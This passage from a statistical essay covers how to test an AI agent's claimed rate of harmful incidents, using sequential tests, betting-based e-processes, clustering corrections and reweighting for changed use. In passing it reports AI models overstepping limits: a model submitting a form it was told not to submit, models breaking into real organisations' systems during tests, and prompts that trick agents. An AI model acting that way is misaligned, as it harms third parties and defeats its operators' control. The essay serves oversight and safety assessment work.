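if c is above μ, and zero otherwise. To make up for choosing the rival after seeing the data, the test uses a higher limit. The limit depends on how long the surveillance may last. If it ends at an expected count of 10, which for our agent is ten million sessions, the limit is 3.47. One incident then rejects the claim only if it comes within the first 12,000 sessions. Two have to come within 139,000 and three within 396,000.

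Kulldorff and Silva measure time in expected counts, so their calculations apply directly to the agent. If the agent's true rate is three per million, the test has a 98.9% chance of rejecting the claim within ten million sessions, and when it does, it takes 2.45 million sessions on average. At two per million, the chance is 68.5% and the average is 4.13 million sessions.

Kulldorff and Silva also found that ignoring very small counts helps. If the assessor requires at least three incidents before rejecting a claim, the limit can fall to 3.06 without raising the overall error. The chance of detecting a doubled rate then rises to 73.3%, and the average time to detect a tripled one falls to 2.31 million sessions. The rule also prevents a rejection based on a single early incident, which many people would distrust.

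Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, applied the test to the country's past vaccination records month by month, as if it had been running from the start. Among people aged 18 to 39 who had received a second dose of an mRNA vaccine, the test signalled a raised rate of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, at the end of September 2021. There had been seven cases by then, compared with the 0.75 predicted from the earlier background rate. In March 2022, more than five months later, the Korean authorities announced that the vaccines caused myocarditis. The test gave no signal for heart attacks, or for an intestinal illness included because vaccines shouldn't affect it.

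This is encouraging, because a developer might have about as few incidents for an agent as the seven cases here. But a live system might have been slower, since Korean insurance claims can take three months or more to become available. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that reports from abroad may also have led doctors to diagnose myocarditis more readily. They also didn't correct for testing many combinations of age, vaccine and dose.

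Other signals have faded. In January 2023, the Vaccine Safety Datalink detected a possible excess of strokes among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's updated booster. According to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*, the signal weakened over the following eight weeks, and no other monitoring system found it. Vaccine researchers therefore treat a signal as a reason to investigate. That seems right for AI incidents too, although a developer may want to restrict the agent during the investigation.

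The maximised test also has two practical limitations, described in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. The analyst has to calculate the limit in advance from the planned number of checks and the data expected at each, and biased data need a separate correction.

Past counts also have to stay fixed. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example in which all four observed illnesses fall in the risky period after vaccination, which would happen by chance 1.2% of the time. If a later review moves one of them out of that period, the probability rises to 11.1%, but the researchers have already rejected the null hypothesis. Silva and Maro propose setting stricter limits from the start, based on how many cases later reviews might remove.

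### Detecting a later rise

Neither of these tests is good at detecting that a safe agent has become dangerous. Suppose the assessor keeps Wald's score running without a lower limit, and the agent has ten incidents in its first ten million sessions, exactly as claimed. This good record lowers the score to about −9. If an update then raises the rate to three per million, the score climbs by an average of only 1.3 per million sessions, so it takes about another nine million sessions to reach 2.89.

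The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, prevents this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + 1.10 for each new incident − 2 for each million new sessions).

A long period without incidents therefore does not offset later ones. With the limit at 2.89 and the score starting from zero, the chart takes an average of 1.8 million sessions to detect a rise to three incidents per million.

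The chart will eventually raise a false alarm, because it never stops. Its users measure reliability by the average time between false alarms, which here is about 24 million sessions, or two to three days for a service with ten million sessions a day. Raising the limit to 5 extends the average to about 230 million sessions, or 23 days, but detecting a tripled rate then takes 3.4 million sessions, or about eight hours. A busy service can use a much higher limit than a small one, because the same change would delay detection by more than five months at a service with 10,000 sessions a day.

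### Betting against the claim

A newer family of methods measures evidence with a bet and doesn't need a planned end date. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical practice, describes the evidence as the winnings of someone who starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

For our agent, the bettor could stake two millionths of their money on an incident in each session. They lose the stake if there is no incident, and their money triples if there is one. At the claimed rate of one incident per million sessions, the rare gain of twice the bettor's money balances the many small losses. If the agent is safer than claimed, the bettor loses on average. After k incidents in t million sessions, the bettor has 3^k × e^(−2t) units, which is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test.

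Statisticians call such a running total an e-process. By definition, if the claim is true, its average value is at most one whenever the bettor stops, even if they use the results so far to decide when to stop.

Ville's inequality turns this into a test. Suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching 20 units. If the claim were true and they had more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, their average total would exceed the one unit they started with, which is impossible in a fair or losing game. More generally, if the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An assessor who wants a 5% error rate can therefore check the total after every session, for as long as the agent runs, and reject the claim if the total reaches 20. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin.

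The bettor above still has to pick a rival rate, since tripling the money at each incident is the best strategy only if the rate is three per million. They can hedge by dividing the first unit equally among three accounts, for rival rates of two, four and ten per million. An incident multiplies the accounts by two, four and ten, and the bettor adds them up. The total is still an e-process, because an average of fair games is fair. If the agent is very unsafe, the third account grows quickly, and if the agent is only somewhat worse than claimed, the first will eventually hold most of the money. The drawback is that each guess starts with only a third of a unit behind it.

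All the rival rates have to be above the claimed rate. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, spread the bets over all possible rates, with the claimed one at the centre. This suits their purpose, which is to detect a difference in either direction. With their formula at its simplest setting, after k incidents and an expected count of L, the total is

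k! × e^L / (1 + L)^(k+1).

For a clean record this reaches 20 when L is about 4.7. If the assessor used it to test the developer's claim, about 4.7 million sessions without an incident would reject it. That would correctly reject a rate of exactly one per million, but the developer claimed *at most* one per million, and the agent seems to be safer than that. If every rival is higher than the claimed rate, the bettor loses money on average at all lower true rates, so the 5% limit also holds at those rates.

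Their two-sided version is still useful for calculating confidence bounds that hold continuously. The assessor applies the test to every possible failure rate and keeps those it hasn't rejected. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average rate at every moment. Allowing for continuous checking makes the intervals wider. It takes 4.7 million clean sessions to bring the sequence's upper bound down to one per million, compared with 3.7 million for an ordinary two-sided 95% interval and three million for the one-sided bound.

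E-processes also make it easy to continue an investigation that somebody else began. Suppose one customer monitors the agent and ends with 5 units, which is suggestive but short of the 20 needed to reject the claim. A second customer starts a new bet on their own sessions and ends with 4. Their results multiply to 20, so they can reject the claim, even though the second customer started monitoring only because of the first result. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) warns that this works only if nobody discards a disappointing result and everyone chooses their bets before seeing the data they bet on. If a third customer ended with half a unit, they would have to include it, and the product would fall to 10.

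### Comparing the methods

Each method rejects the claim only if a given number of incidents occurs within a certain number of sessions, and that limit differs between methods. The mixture in this table is the bet on two, four and ten per million.

| Incidents | One planned check | Wald, against three per million | Maximised, up to ten million sessions | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,000 | never | 12,000 | never |
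| 2 | 355,000 | never | 139,000 | 91,000 |
| 3 | 818,000 | 203,000 | 396,000 | 376,000 |
| 4 | 1.37 million | 752,000 | 745,000 | 691,000 |
| 5 | 1.97 million | 1.30 million | 1.16 million | 1.06 million |

Three incidents in half a million sessions would be enough to reject the claim for an assessor who had planned a single check at that exposure, but not for one who had been checking continuously. The two assessors need different amounts of evidence, even with the same agent and the same record, because the second would also have rejected the claim on many other records.

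The next table compares false alarms and delay. The delays assume that the true rate is three per million from the start.

| Method | Chance of rejecting a claim that is exactly true | Average sessions needed | Chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 4.7% | 3.9 million | the exposure |
| Wald | about 3.4% | 2.1 million | one rival rate |
| Maximised | 5% in ten million sessions | 2.5 million | the length of surveillance |
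| Mixture | at most 5%, however long it runs | 3.0 million | several rival rates |
| CUSUM, limit 2.89 | one false alarm per 24 million sessions | 1.8 million | one rival rate and a limit |

Wald's test looks fast partly because its average includes the roughly one in ten runs in which it wrongly accepts the claim. The single check also misses a tripled rate 10% of the time, and the maximised test misses it 1% of the time. The mixture and the CUSUM chart eventually detect the tripled rate.

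I would use the mixture to judge whether one version of the agent meets its claim. At a rate of three incidents per million sessions, it takes about half a million sessions longer than the maximised test, but it doesn't require deciding in advance when monitoring will end. This is useful because a developer may not know how long it will keep a version in use. However, the mixture is no better than Wald's test at detecting a late rise in the incident rate. After ten incidents in ten million sessions, the bettor has about 0.015 units left and would have to win back most of their money before reaching 20. It therefore makes sense to run a CUSUM chart as well and treat the chart's alarms as reasons to look more closely.

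### Sequential tests on AI systems

Software companies use sequential tests when they release new versions. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes their use at Netflix for canary tests, which try a new version on a small share of traffic. The sequential test can stop a faulty release automatically as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Researchers have recently begun to apply the same methods to AI.

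In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues applied e-processes to audits in which the auditor decides what to test next based on earlier results. Such audits are efficient, but they can't use ordinary tests, which require a plan made in advance. The auditor bets that the system's accuracy falls below a target on some group of inputs making up at least 5% of the total. The auditor can switch groups at any time, and the system fails the audit if the winnings reach 20.

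In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew where the system was weak could prove the weakness with as few as 15 to 25 observations. The researchers also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. Its answers matched those of human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

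These audits need so few observations because the failures they look for are common. No betting strategy could test a rate of one in a million with 25 random sessions. An audit could still help refute the developer's claim indirectly by finding a trigger for harmful actions, like the spreadsheets in the earlier example, that is common enough to push the overall rate above one in a million. A pass is harder to interpret. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems with a serious weakness because they had rarely tested where the weakness occurred.

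Many developers use a second language model as a judge to score their product's output, and the company that provides the judge may update it without telling anyone. If the new judge is stricter, the score falls although the product hasn't changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes running two e-processes. One monitors the scores of new output. The other has the current judge regularly re-score 200 examples that people have already scored. These examples never change, so only a change in the judge can alter its scores on them. If both e-processes raise an alarm at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the judge.

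Li tested this on ratings of an AI assistant's answers. When a newer model replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. When Li told the judge to score more strictly, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. The method depends on having enough fixed examples. With 50 of them, re-scored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. It also detected a real decline in the product in only 41 of 60 runs. A decline that coincides with a change of judge may go undetected until someone has dealt with the judge.

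Li also ran an ordinary 5% test at every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the e-process. A CUSUM-type detector, which Li had tuned on separate data, raised false alarms in 8% of runs but detected the newer judge only 8% of the time. An assessor who uses a model to find our agent's harmful actions in the logs could take the same precaution, using a fixed set of sessions that people have already classified.

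The guarantee of an e-process holds only if the data behave as its model assumes. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, August 2026) reports a test of a monitor of this kind, used to decide when a forecasting system should adapt to new conditions. The monitor's model assumed that, as long as nothing had changed, the forecast errors were equally likely to come in any order. On artificial data for which this was true, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real data sets, including weather and road traffic, it raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs, although Han and Qu expected alarms in at most about 7.

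Some of those alarms may have been correct, because real weather and traffic do change. Han and Qu therefore ran the whole system on artificial data that contained no change, and it still raised alarms in all 60 runs. The forecasting system kept correcting itself, so each error depended on earlier ones, and the monitor flagged the resulting pattern as a change. Replacing the monitor with detectors that combine CUSUM and e-processes didn't help on the real data. The alarms also did harm by making the system adapt more aggressively. In one run, this made a brief disturbance in the weather data about twelve times worse.

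Han and Qu recommend testing any such monitor, as deployed, on data in which nothing is wrong. For our agent, this could mean feeding the monitor simulated incidents at the claimed rate, some of them in clusters. Suppose a single attack causes three incidents in one afternoon. A bettor who triples their money at each incident then has 27 times as much, and may reject the claim because of that one attack.

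## What if incidents come in clusters?

Every method so far treats three incidents from one attack as three separate pieces of evidence against the developer's claim. That overstates the evidence, because once the attack began, the second and third incidents were likely whatever the agent's usual failure rate. When incidents cluster, high counts and clean records are both more common than the Poisson model predicts. Tests therefore reject too many true claims, and clean records support false ones more often than they should.

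### Where clusters come from

AI incidents are rarely independent. An agent may repeat a mistake within one task. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which had instructions to stop before submitting a form, submitted it several times during a test because it expected another confirmation page. Incidents may also cluster because a user retries a harmful task or because a prompt that tricks the agent spreads from one user to another. If a customer gives the agent permissions it shouldn't have, incidents may recur at that customer until somebody notices.

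All copies of a model also share the same defects, but this alone doesn't produce clusters. Suppose a certain kind of spreadsheet makes every copy of our agent delete records. If such spreadsheets turn up at random, the incidents are still independent. The incidents cluster if many such spreadsheets arrive together, perhaps because a popular accounting program starts exporting them. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a similar pattern in control software, whose inputs can drift into a range that causes failures and stay there for a while. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely.

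Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a real example of clustering. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet, and found six in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six break-ins were at the same company during the same exercise, so Anthropic counted three incidents. All six runs were in one partner's test environments, where a configuration mistake had left internet access open.

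### Dependence and differences in rate

Incidents can also be unevenly spread because the failure rate differs between deployments, even when no incident makes another more likely. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that sent some requests to the wrong servers. At its peak, the fault affected 0.18% of requests to one model on Amazon's Bedrock service, while on Google's Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004%. The fault also made incidents dependent on each other, because the routing was "sticky" and a user who had reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again.

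Even if customers have different incident rates, the total count still follows the Poisson model as long as the mix of customers stays the same. The total becomes more variable only if something that many sessions share differs from one record to the next, such as whether an attack is under way or whether one very large customer is careless.

Two incidents at the same customer may mean that the customer has always had a high incident rate, or that the first incident led to the second. Timing helps distinguish these explanations, since a steadily high rate scatters incidents over months, while retries and attacks cause incidents within hours or days of each other.

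### Overdispersion

Statisticians measure clustering with the variance-to-mean ratio of the count. In the Poisson model, the variance equals the mean, so the ratio is 1. Counts are overdispersed when the ratio is above 1, meaning they vary more than they would if incidents occurred independently at a constant rate. If attacks on our agent occur independently and each causes exactly four incidents, the ratio is 4.

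The usual model for overdispersed counts is the negative binomial, which is a Poisson count whose rate varies. Let μ be the expected count on average, and suppose that conditions during a particular record multiply it by a factor G. This factor has an average of 1 and follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, with variance 1/k. The variance of the count then has two parts. The Poisson variation contributes μ, and the variation in conditions contributes μ²/k, so

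variance = μ + μ²/k = μ(1 + μ/k).

Averaging the Poisson probabilities over all values of G gives the chance of exactly x incidents:

P(x) = [Γ(k + x) / (x! Γ(k))] × [k / (k + μ)]^k × [μ / (k + μ)]^x,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small k means strong clustering, and as k grows the formula approaches the Poisson one. Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, applies this model to the number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect, which varies greatly in diseases such as SARS and measles.

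In three million sessions at the claimed rate, our agent has an expected count of 3. If the variance is 12 instead of 3, the ratio is 4 and k is 1. The formula then simplifies to

P(x) = (1/4) × (3/4)^x,

and the chance of at least c incidents is (3/4)^c. For seven incidents this is 0.13, compared with 0.034 in the Poisson model. An assessor who rejects the claim at the usual threshold of seven would therefore be wrong 13% of the time if the claim were exactly true. Ten incidents still have a probability of 5.6%, so rejection at the 5% level takes 11.

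Clustering raises the chance of a clean record from 5% to 25%. How much longer the record must be depends on how the variation changes as sessions accumulate. If the same conditions persist throughout, k stays at 1 and the chance of no incidents is 1/(1 + μ). This falls to 5% only when μ reaches 19, so the developer needs 19 million clean sessions instead of three million. More sessions are needed because the record may come from an unusually quiet period, and further sessions in that period are poor evidence about other periods.

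If each block of three million sessions instead has new, independent conditions, it has a one in four chance of having no incidents, and about 6.5 million sessions are enough. A busy service can run 19 million sessions in two days, but the same number spread over several months would be better evidence.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of the ratio at three million sessions, using a claimed rate of one per million.

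| Variance-to-mean ratio | Incidents needed to reject the claim at 3 million sessions | Clean sessions needed if conditions keep changing | Clean sessions needed if conditions persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| 2 | 9 | 4.3 million | 5.1 million |
| 4 | 11 | 6.5 million | 19 million |
| 10 | 15 | 12 million | 2.7 billion |

Clustering is a much bigger problem for supporting a claim than for rejecting one. Enough incidents will reject a claim however strongly they cluster. The chance of at least c incidents can't exceed the expected count divided by c, because otherwise the average would be higher than the expected count. Sixty incidents in three million sessions are therefore always enough to reject the claim at the 5% level, as is a single incident within the first 50,000 sessions.

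If there is more than a 5% chance that conditions rule out incidents throughout the record, perhaps because nobody is attacking the agent, no number of clean sessions can support the claim at 95% confidence.

### Many sessions from the same user

When sessions come in groups of known size, such as 100 per user, the design effect shows how much the grouping matters. Let p be the average failure rate, m the number of sessions per user and ρ the correlation between two sessions by the same user. The variance of a user's count is the sum of m separate variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). Adding them gives

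variance = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The last factor is the design effect. When failures are rare, it is also the variance-to-mean ratio, and ρ is almost exactly the probability that a session fails given that another session by the same user has failed.

Even a small correlation between a user's sessions can have a large effect when each user runs many of them. Suppose 30,000 users run 100 sessions each, three million in total. A correlation of 3% gives a design effect of about 4, because each incident comes with an average of about three more among that user's other 99 sessions.

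The chance of repetition may also be large. Anthropic later simulated one of the situations in which its models had attacked real systems, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. If a few of our users put the agent in a similar situation in every session, and other users never did, ρ would be about 0.8 and the design effect about 80.

Dividing the exposure by the design effect gives a rough number of independent sessions. With a design effect of 4, three million sessions count as about 750,000, so a clean record has to cover 12 million sessions to support the claim. This requirement is cautious because, if clusters occur independently, a design effect of 4 requires that many clean sessions only when every cluster contains exactly four incidents. The table's figure of 6.5 million is lower because it assumes a mixture of single incidents and larger clusters,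 which makes a clean record less likely if the claim is false.

### Why a few incidents can't measure clustering

Ideally, the assessor would estimate the ratio from the incidents themselves, but a handful is too few to do this reliably. Lloyd-Smith simulated 10,000 data sets of 10 to 300 counts for each combination of settings. The estimates of k were usually too high, especially in small samples, which makes clustering look weaker than it is. A record with no incidents gives no estimate of k. Leaving out groups that had no incidents, as a developer would by listing only the customers who reported one, also biases the estimate upward, and larger samples don't correct this.

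Three incidents with no apparent connection are weak evidence of independence. Under the negative binomial model with a ratio of 4 and independent clusters, three incidents have a 1 in 6 chance of coming from three different clusters. Two incidents from the same user are much more informative. If three independent incidents fell at random among 30,000 equally active users, the chance of any two sharing a user would be about 1 in 10,000. Such a pair is strong evidence of clustering or of different rates between users, but it doesn't show how large a cluster might become.

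### What can an assessor do?

*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* treats statistical correction as a last resort, after a search for the cause of the extra variation. That is good advice for AI incidents, because an investigation can often find a cause such as a faulty configuration. If the cause remains unclear, the assessor can count clusters instead of incidents, use a measure of clustering from more common events, or report results for a range of ratios.

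Counting clusters roughly restores the Poisson model, because separate attacks and separate faults are more likely to be independent than the incidents they cause. But it hides the amount of harm, since an attack that damages 500 customers counts the same as an attack that damages one. Whoever decides which incidents belong together also has a lot of influence over the result. Anthropic's review can be counted as six runs, three incidents or one configuration mistake. The lower 95% bounds are then about 1.9, 0.6 and 0.04 per 100,000 runs, so the highest is about 50 times the lowest. The developer should define what counts as a cluster before any incidents occur.

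To test a claim about incidents with a cluster count, you also need to know the average cluster size. If each attack causes four incidents, a claim of one incident per million sessions allows only one attack per four million sessions. The average is hard to estimate from a few clusters because one rare, very large cluster could account for most of the harm.

When there are too few serious incidents to measure clustering, we can measure it in more common events. Geneticists face a similar problem when they have only three samples for each gene, so *A Transcriptome Response of Bread Wheat* groups genes with similar average counts and estimates the variation for each group. Our developer could measure clustering in harmful actions that a permission check blocked, if there are hundreds of them.

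The result depends on whether the developer borrows the variance-to-mean ratio or k. Suppose blocked actions average 300 per three million sessions with a variance of 90,300, so the ratio is 301 and k is 1. If the extra variation comes from shared conditions that affect serious incidents equally, k carries over and gives serious incidents a ratio of 4. Using 301 for them would greatly overstate their clustering. But if blocked actions and serious incidents both come in independent clusters of about four, the ratio carries over and k doesn't. Either way, the developer is tacitly assuming that the two kinds of event cluster alike. Serious incidents could cluster more, because attackers who want to cause serious harm may well concentrate on it.

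The remaining option is to report how the verdict changes with the ratio. Seven incidents in three million sessions are enough to reject the claim if incidents are independent, but not if the ratio is above about 1.2. Eleven incidents are enough for ratios up to 4. Reporting this range shows the uncertainty, but it can let a bad agent avoid rejection. If a developer insists that the ratio might be 10, its agent could have 14 incidents, nearly five times the expected count, without the assessor rejecting the claim.

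Hospital regulators also have to weigh false alarms against missed problems. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, compared methods for finding hospitals with unusual death rates after heart procedures. Without a correction for overdispersion, the standard method flagged several more hospitals than the other methods did. Some variation between hospitals may come from differences in patients' health that statisticians can't fully adjust for, so the correction protects hospitals from unfair suspicion. But *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, found that units within limits widened by such a correction may still differ systematically, so treating their differences as chance can leave a real problem uninvestigated.

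For the agent, it makes sense to publish both the number of incidents and the number of clusters, along with the highest ratio at which the verdict still holds. Readers can then see whether a rejection depends on a single attack, and a developer can't make a large attack look small by calling it one event.

### Conservative inference without independence

Salako and Zhao allow for doubt about independence in CBI by using a model with two unknowns. One is x, the probability that any given session fails, and the other is λ, the probability that a session fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals x, sessions are independent. If λ is higher, failures tend to follow failures and successes tend to follow successes, which is positive dependence. If λ is lower, failures and successes alternate more often than they would if sessions were independent.

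As before, the assessor states a confidence θ that the agent meets its engineering goal ε. The assessor now adds a probability φ that sessions are positively dependent. The assessor can also state a probability of negative dependence, but Salako and Zhao found that this has almost no effect after a clean record.

The worst prior puts all of φ on an agent that barely breaks the claim and for which λ is 1. Such an agent either fails in every session or never fails. With a failure rate of one in a million, it has a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of a clean record, however long the record is. Clean use can therefore never count against this possibility. When φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence c after n clean sessions satisfies approximately

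c / (1 − c) ≈ θe^(−nε) / [(1 − θ − φ)e^(−np) + φ],

where p is the claimed rate. Without the φ terms, this is the earlier formula for independent sessions.

Suppose again that the assessor is 90% confident that our agent fails at most once in 100 million sessions. If they also give positive dependence a probability of 1%, they need about 890,000 clean sessions to reach 95% confidence in the claim, compared with 755,000 if they assumed independence. But confidence peaks at 98.8% after about 6.8 million clean sessions and then declines. It falls below 95% after about 156 million and reaches 50% after 450 million. If they give positive dependence a probability of 5%, confidence never reaches 95%.

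Confidence declines because even a good agent should eventually fail. An agent that fails at exactly the goal rate has only a 1% chance of completing 450 million sessions without an incident, while the agent that never fails after a good start is almost certain to complete them. Salako and Zhao proved in their first paper on the subject that conservative confidence tends to zero in this way whenever the assessor allows for positive dependence and has a continuous prior for the failure rate.

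Small doubts about independence can also change the bounds a lot. In a later example, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure, and assuming independence gives a 99% bound of 4.7 failures per 100,000 demands. If the assessor gives positive dependence a probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to one failure per ten demands.

Confidence doesn't decline if the software might have no faults, as may be true of a simple reactor protection system. Fault-free software explains an endless clean record as well as perfect dependence does, so confidence levels off instead of falling. Our agent is too complex for anyone to argue that it might have no faults.

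A few failures can also prevent the decline. A few incidents among many clean sessions rule out an agent that always fails or never fails. In Salako and Zhao's self-driving car example, confidence eventually falls as a clean record grows, but it can eventually approach certainty if the record includes some failures. A sufficiently long clean record can therefore give less confidence than an equally long one with a few failures. Each failure still adds a great deal to the distance that the cars must drive, and consecutive failures add more than isolated ones. If the failures are isolated and the assessor's belief in positive dependence is at least as strong as their belief in the goal, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however far the cars drive.

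In this model, an agent with a λ of 1 never fails again after its first successful session, so the declining confidence is about a failure rate that no longer matters to its users. Incidents are therefore not good news. The model also links each session only to the one before, which poorly describes an agent with thousands of simultaneous sessions, where the previous session usually belongs to a different user.

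The underlying doubt is still reasonable. Salako and Zhao point out that a long clean record may come from tests that were too easy or from a check that misses failures, and either could make an unsafe agent look safe for as long as the problem lasts. More clean sessions can't rule out these explanations. A developer with several million clean sessions would do better to show that those sessions included difficult tasks and real attacks, and that its monitoring would have caught a harmful action.

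## What if the model or its use has changed?

A record describes one version of the agent doing the work that customers gave it at the time. Whether to keep the agent running depends on what it will do next, when customers may bring different work or the developer may have replaced the model. Old sessions can still count as evidence after such a change, but each should often get less weight than a session with the current model and work.

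### New use, same agent

Musa's *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) shows how a developer can use the operational profile, the mix of work a system is given, to focus effort and testing on the functions people use most.

Suppose 99% of our agent's sessions are ordinary and produce 0.1 harmful actions per million. The other 1% are risky, perhaps because the agent reads documents from strangers, and produce 50 per million. The overall rate is

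0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 50 ≈ 0.6 per million,

so the developer's claim is true. If the risky share rises to 5%, the rate rises to 2.6 per million and the claim is false, although nobody has altered the agent. The claim stops being true once the risky share passes about 1.8%, which could happen when the developer signs up one large customer.

An accurate average can also be of little use to a particular customer. If 30% of a customer's sessions are risky, that customer faces 15 harmful actions per million sessions, whatever the overall rate. Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that claims should name the users they cover. He cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so its inferred reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

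In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three language models read official web pages and list the hazard warnings for a chemical. The weakest model made no errors in 20 runs on chemicals with a single warning, but failed in 30 of 70 runs on chemicals with several. A company that switched from single-warning chemicals to ones with several would see a much higher failure rate from the same model.

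Monitoring only the system can miss such a shift. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about robots, whose routes and tasks can change while their performance on each task stays the same. It measures the change in use by adding up the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each type of use and halving the total, which gives a number from 0 to 1. For our agent, the move from 1% to 5% risky sessions scores only 0.04, while a move of 40% of sessions between two equally safe types would score 0.4. We therefore also need the failure rate of each type to tell whether a change in use matters.

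### Reweighting a record

If the developer knows the failure rate for each type of session, it can calculate the overall rate for any new mix by multiplying each rate by that type's new share of sessions and adding the results. In practice, it has only estimates, and those for rare types are based on few sessions.

If three million sessions, 1% of them risky, pass without an incident, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is one per million for that mix of sessions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to calculate a bound from the same record when the mix changes. The record rules out, at 95% confidence, any combination of failure rates for risky and other sessions that would have produced more than about three incidents on average. The new bound is the highest overall rate that the remaining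 combinations allow under the new mix.

To find it, imagine assigning those three expected incidents to the types of session so as to make the new rate as high as possible. The worst choice is to assign all of them to the type whose share has grown by the largest factor. Here that is the risky type, with 30,000 sessions in the record, so its rate could be as high as 3/30,000, or 100 per million. At a 5% share it would contribute 5 per million to the overall rate. In general,

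upper bound ≈ 3 × the largest value of (new share / sessions in the record),

where the largest value is taken over all types. The bound has risen fivefold because the risky share has. Equivalently, only 600,000 of the three million sessions are still relevant: all 30,000 risky ones, and 570,000 ordinary ones to go with them in the new proportions.

An earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which Bishop and Povyakalo criticise, is far too optimistic. It effectively divides the three expected incidents among the types according to their new shares. That assigns only 5% of them to the risky type and gives a bound of 1.2 per million for our agent instead of 5. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, Ehrenberger's bound is about a twentieth of the correct one.

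The developer can restore the original bound of one per million with 120,000 more clean sessions if all of them are risky. Collecting that many risky sessions from the old mix would take 12 million sessions. The extra test would also be more likely to detect a high failure rate in risky sessions. If they produce 50 harmful actions per million, the agent has a 1 in 400 chance of getting through 120,000 of them without an incident, compared with the 17% chance it had of getting through the original three million.

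Bishop and Povyakalo recommend adding such tests before the mix changes. In their example, 3,000 tests cover five types, but only six are of the rarest type. If the share of that type might rise by ten percentage points, the exact bound could rise from about 1 to 40 failures per 1,000 uses. Adding 300 tests of that type limits the rise to about 2.2 per 1,000, and adding 300 of every type prevents it.

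The formula covers only records with no failures. After an incident, the assessor can calculate a separate upper bound for each type of session, splitting the 5% chance of error between the bounds, then weight each bound by that type's share of the new mix and add the results. If one of the 30,000 risky sessions had ended in an incident, the combined upper bound for the new mix would be about 10.5 incidents per million sessions.

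Reweighting can't make up for missing data on a type of session the agent has never run. If one session in a thousand is of such a type, the agent could fail in all of them and still be consistent with the record, so the upper bound on its failure rate can't be below 1,000 per million sessions. Zhao likewise notes that weighted tests can't replace observations of uses the tests left out.

The shares are also uncertain. Suppose somebody classifies a random sample of 1,000 sessions and finds ten risky ones. The 95% interval for the risky share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so even if the failure rates of both types were known exactly, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.34 to 1.01 per million. Most developers can easily narrow this range by classifying more sessions. Uncertainty about use can also be the smaller problem. When Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of single-warning chemicals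 vary from 5% to 35%, instead of fixing it at 20%, the range for their system's failure probability widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, and most of that range came from uncertainty about the models.

Choosing the types is harder. Sessions that look alike to the developer may differ in ways that affect how often the model fails. Zhao cites a study in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Two customers could therefore have the same share of "spreadsheet sessions" but different failure rates. Narrower types would capture more of these differences, but each would contain fewer sessions, and the bound depends on the worst-covered type.

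### Can an old version's sessions count for a new one?

The most cautious rule is to restart the count from zero after each update. But under that rule, a developer that updates its agent monthly and runs fewer than three million sessions a month could never support its claim by the rule of three. Adding the old sessions to the new ones is safe only if the update made nothing worse.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends CBI to cases between these rules. CBI gives the worst conclusion consistent with a few stated beliefs. The extension treats the failure rates of the old version, A, and the new version, B, as separate unknowns. As before, the assessor is 90% confident that A met its engineering goal of a failure rate one hundredth of the claimed one. The assessor also states how confident they are that B's failure rate is no higher than A's.

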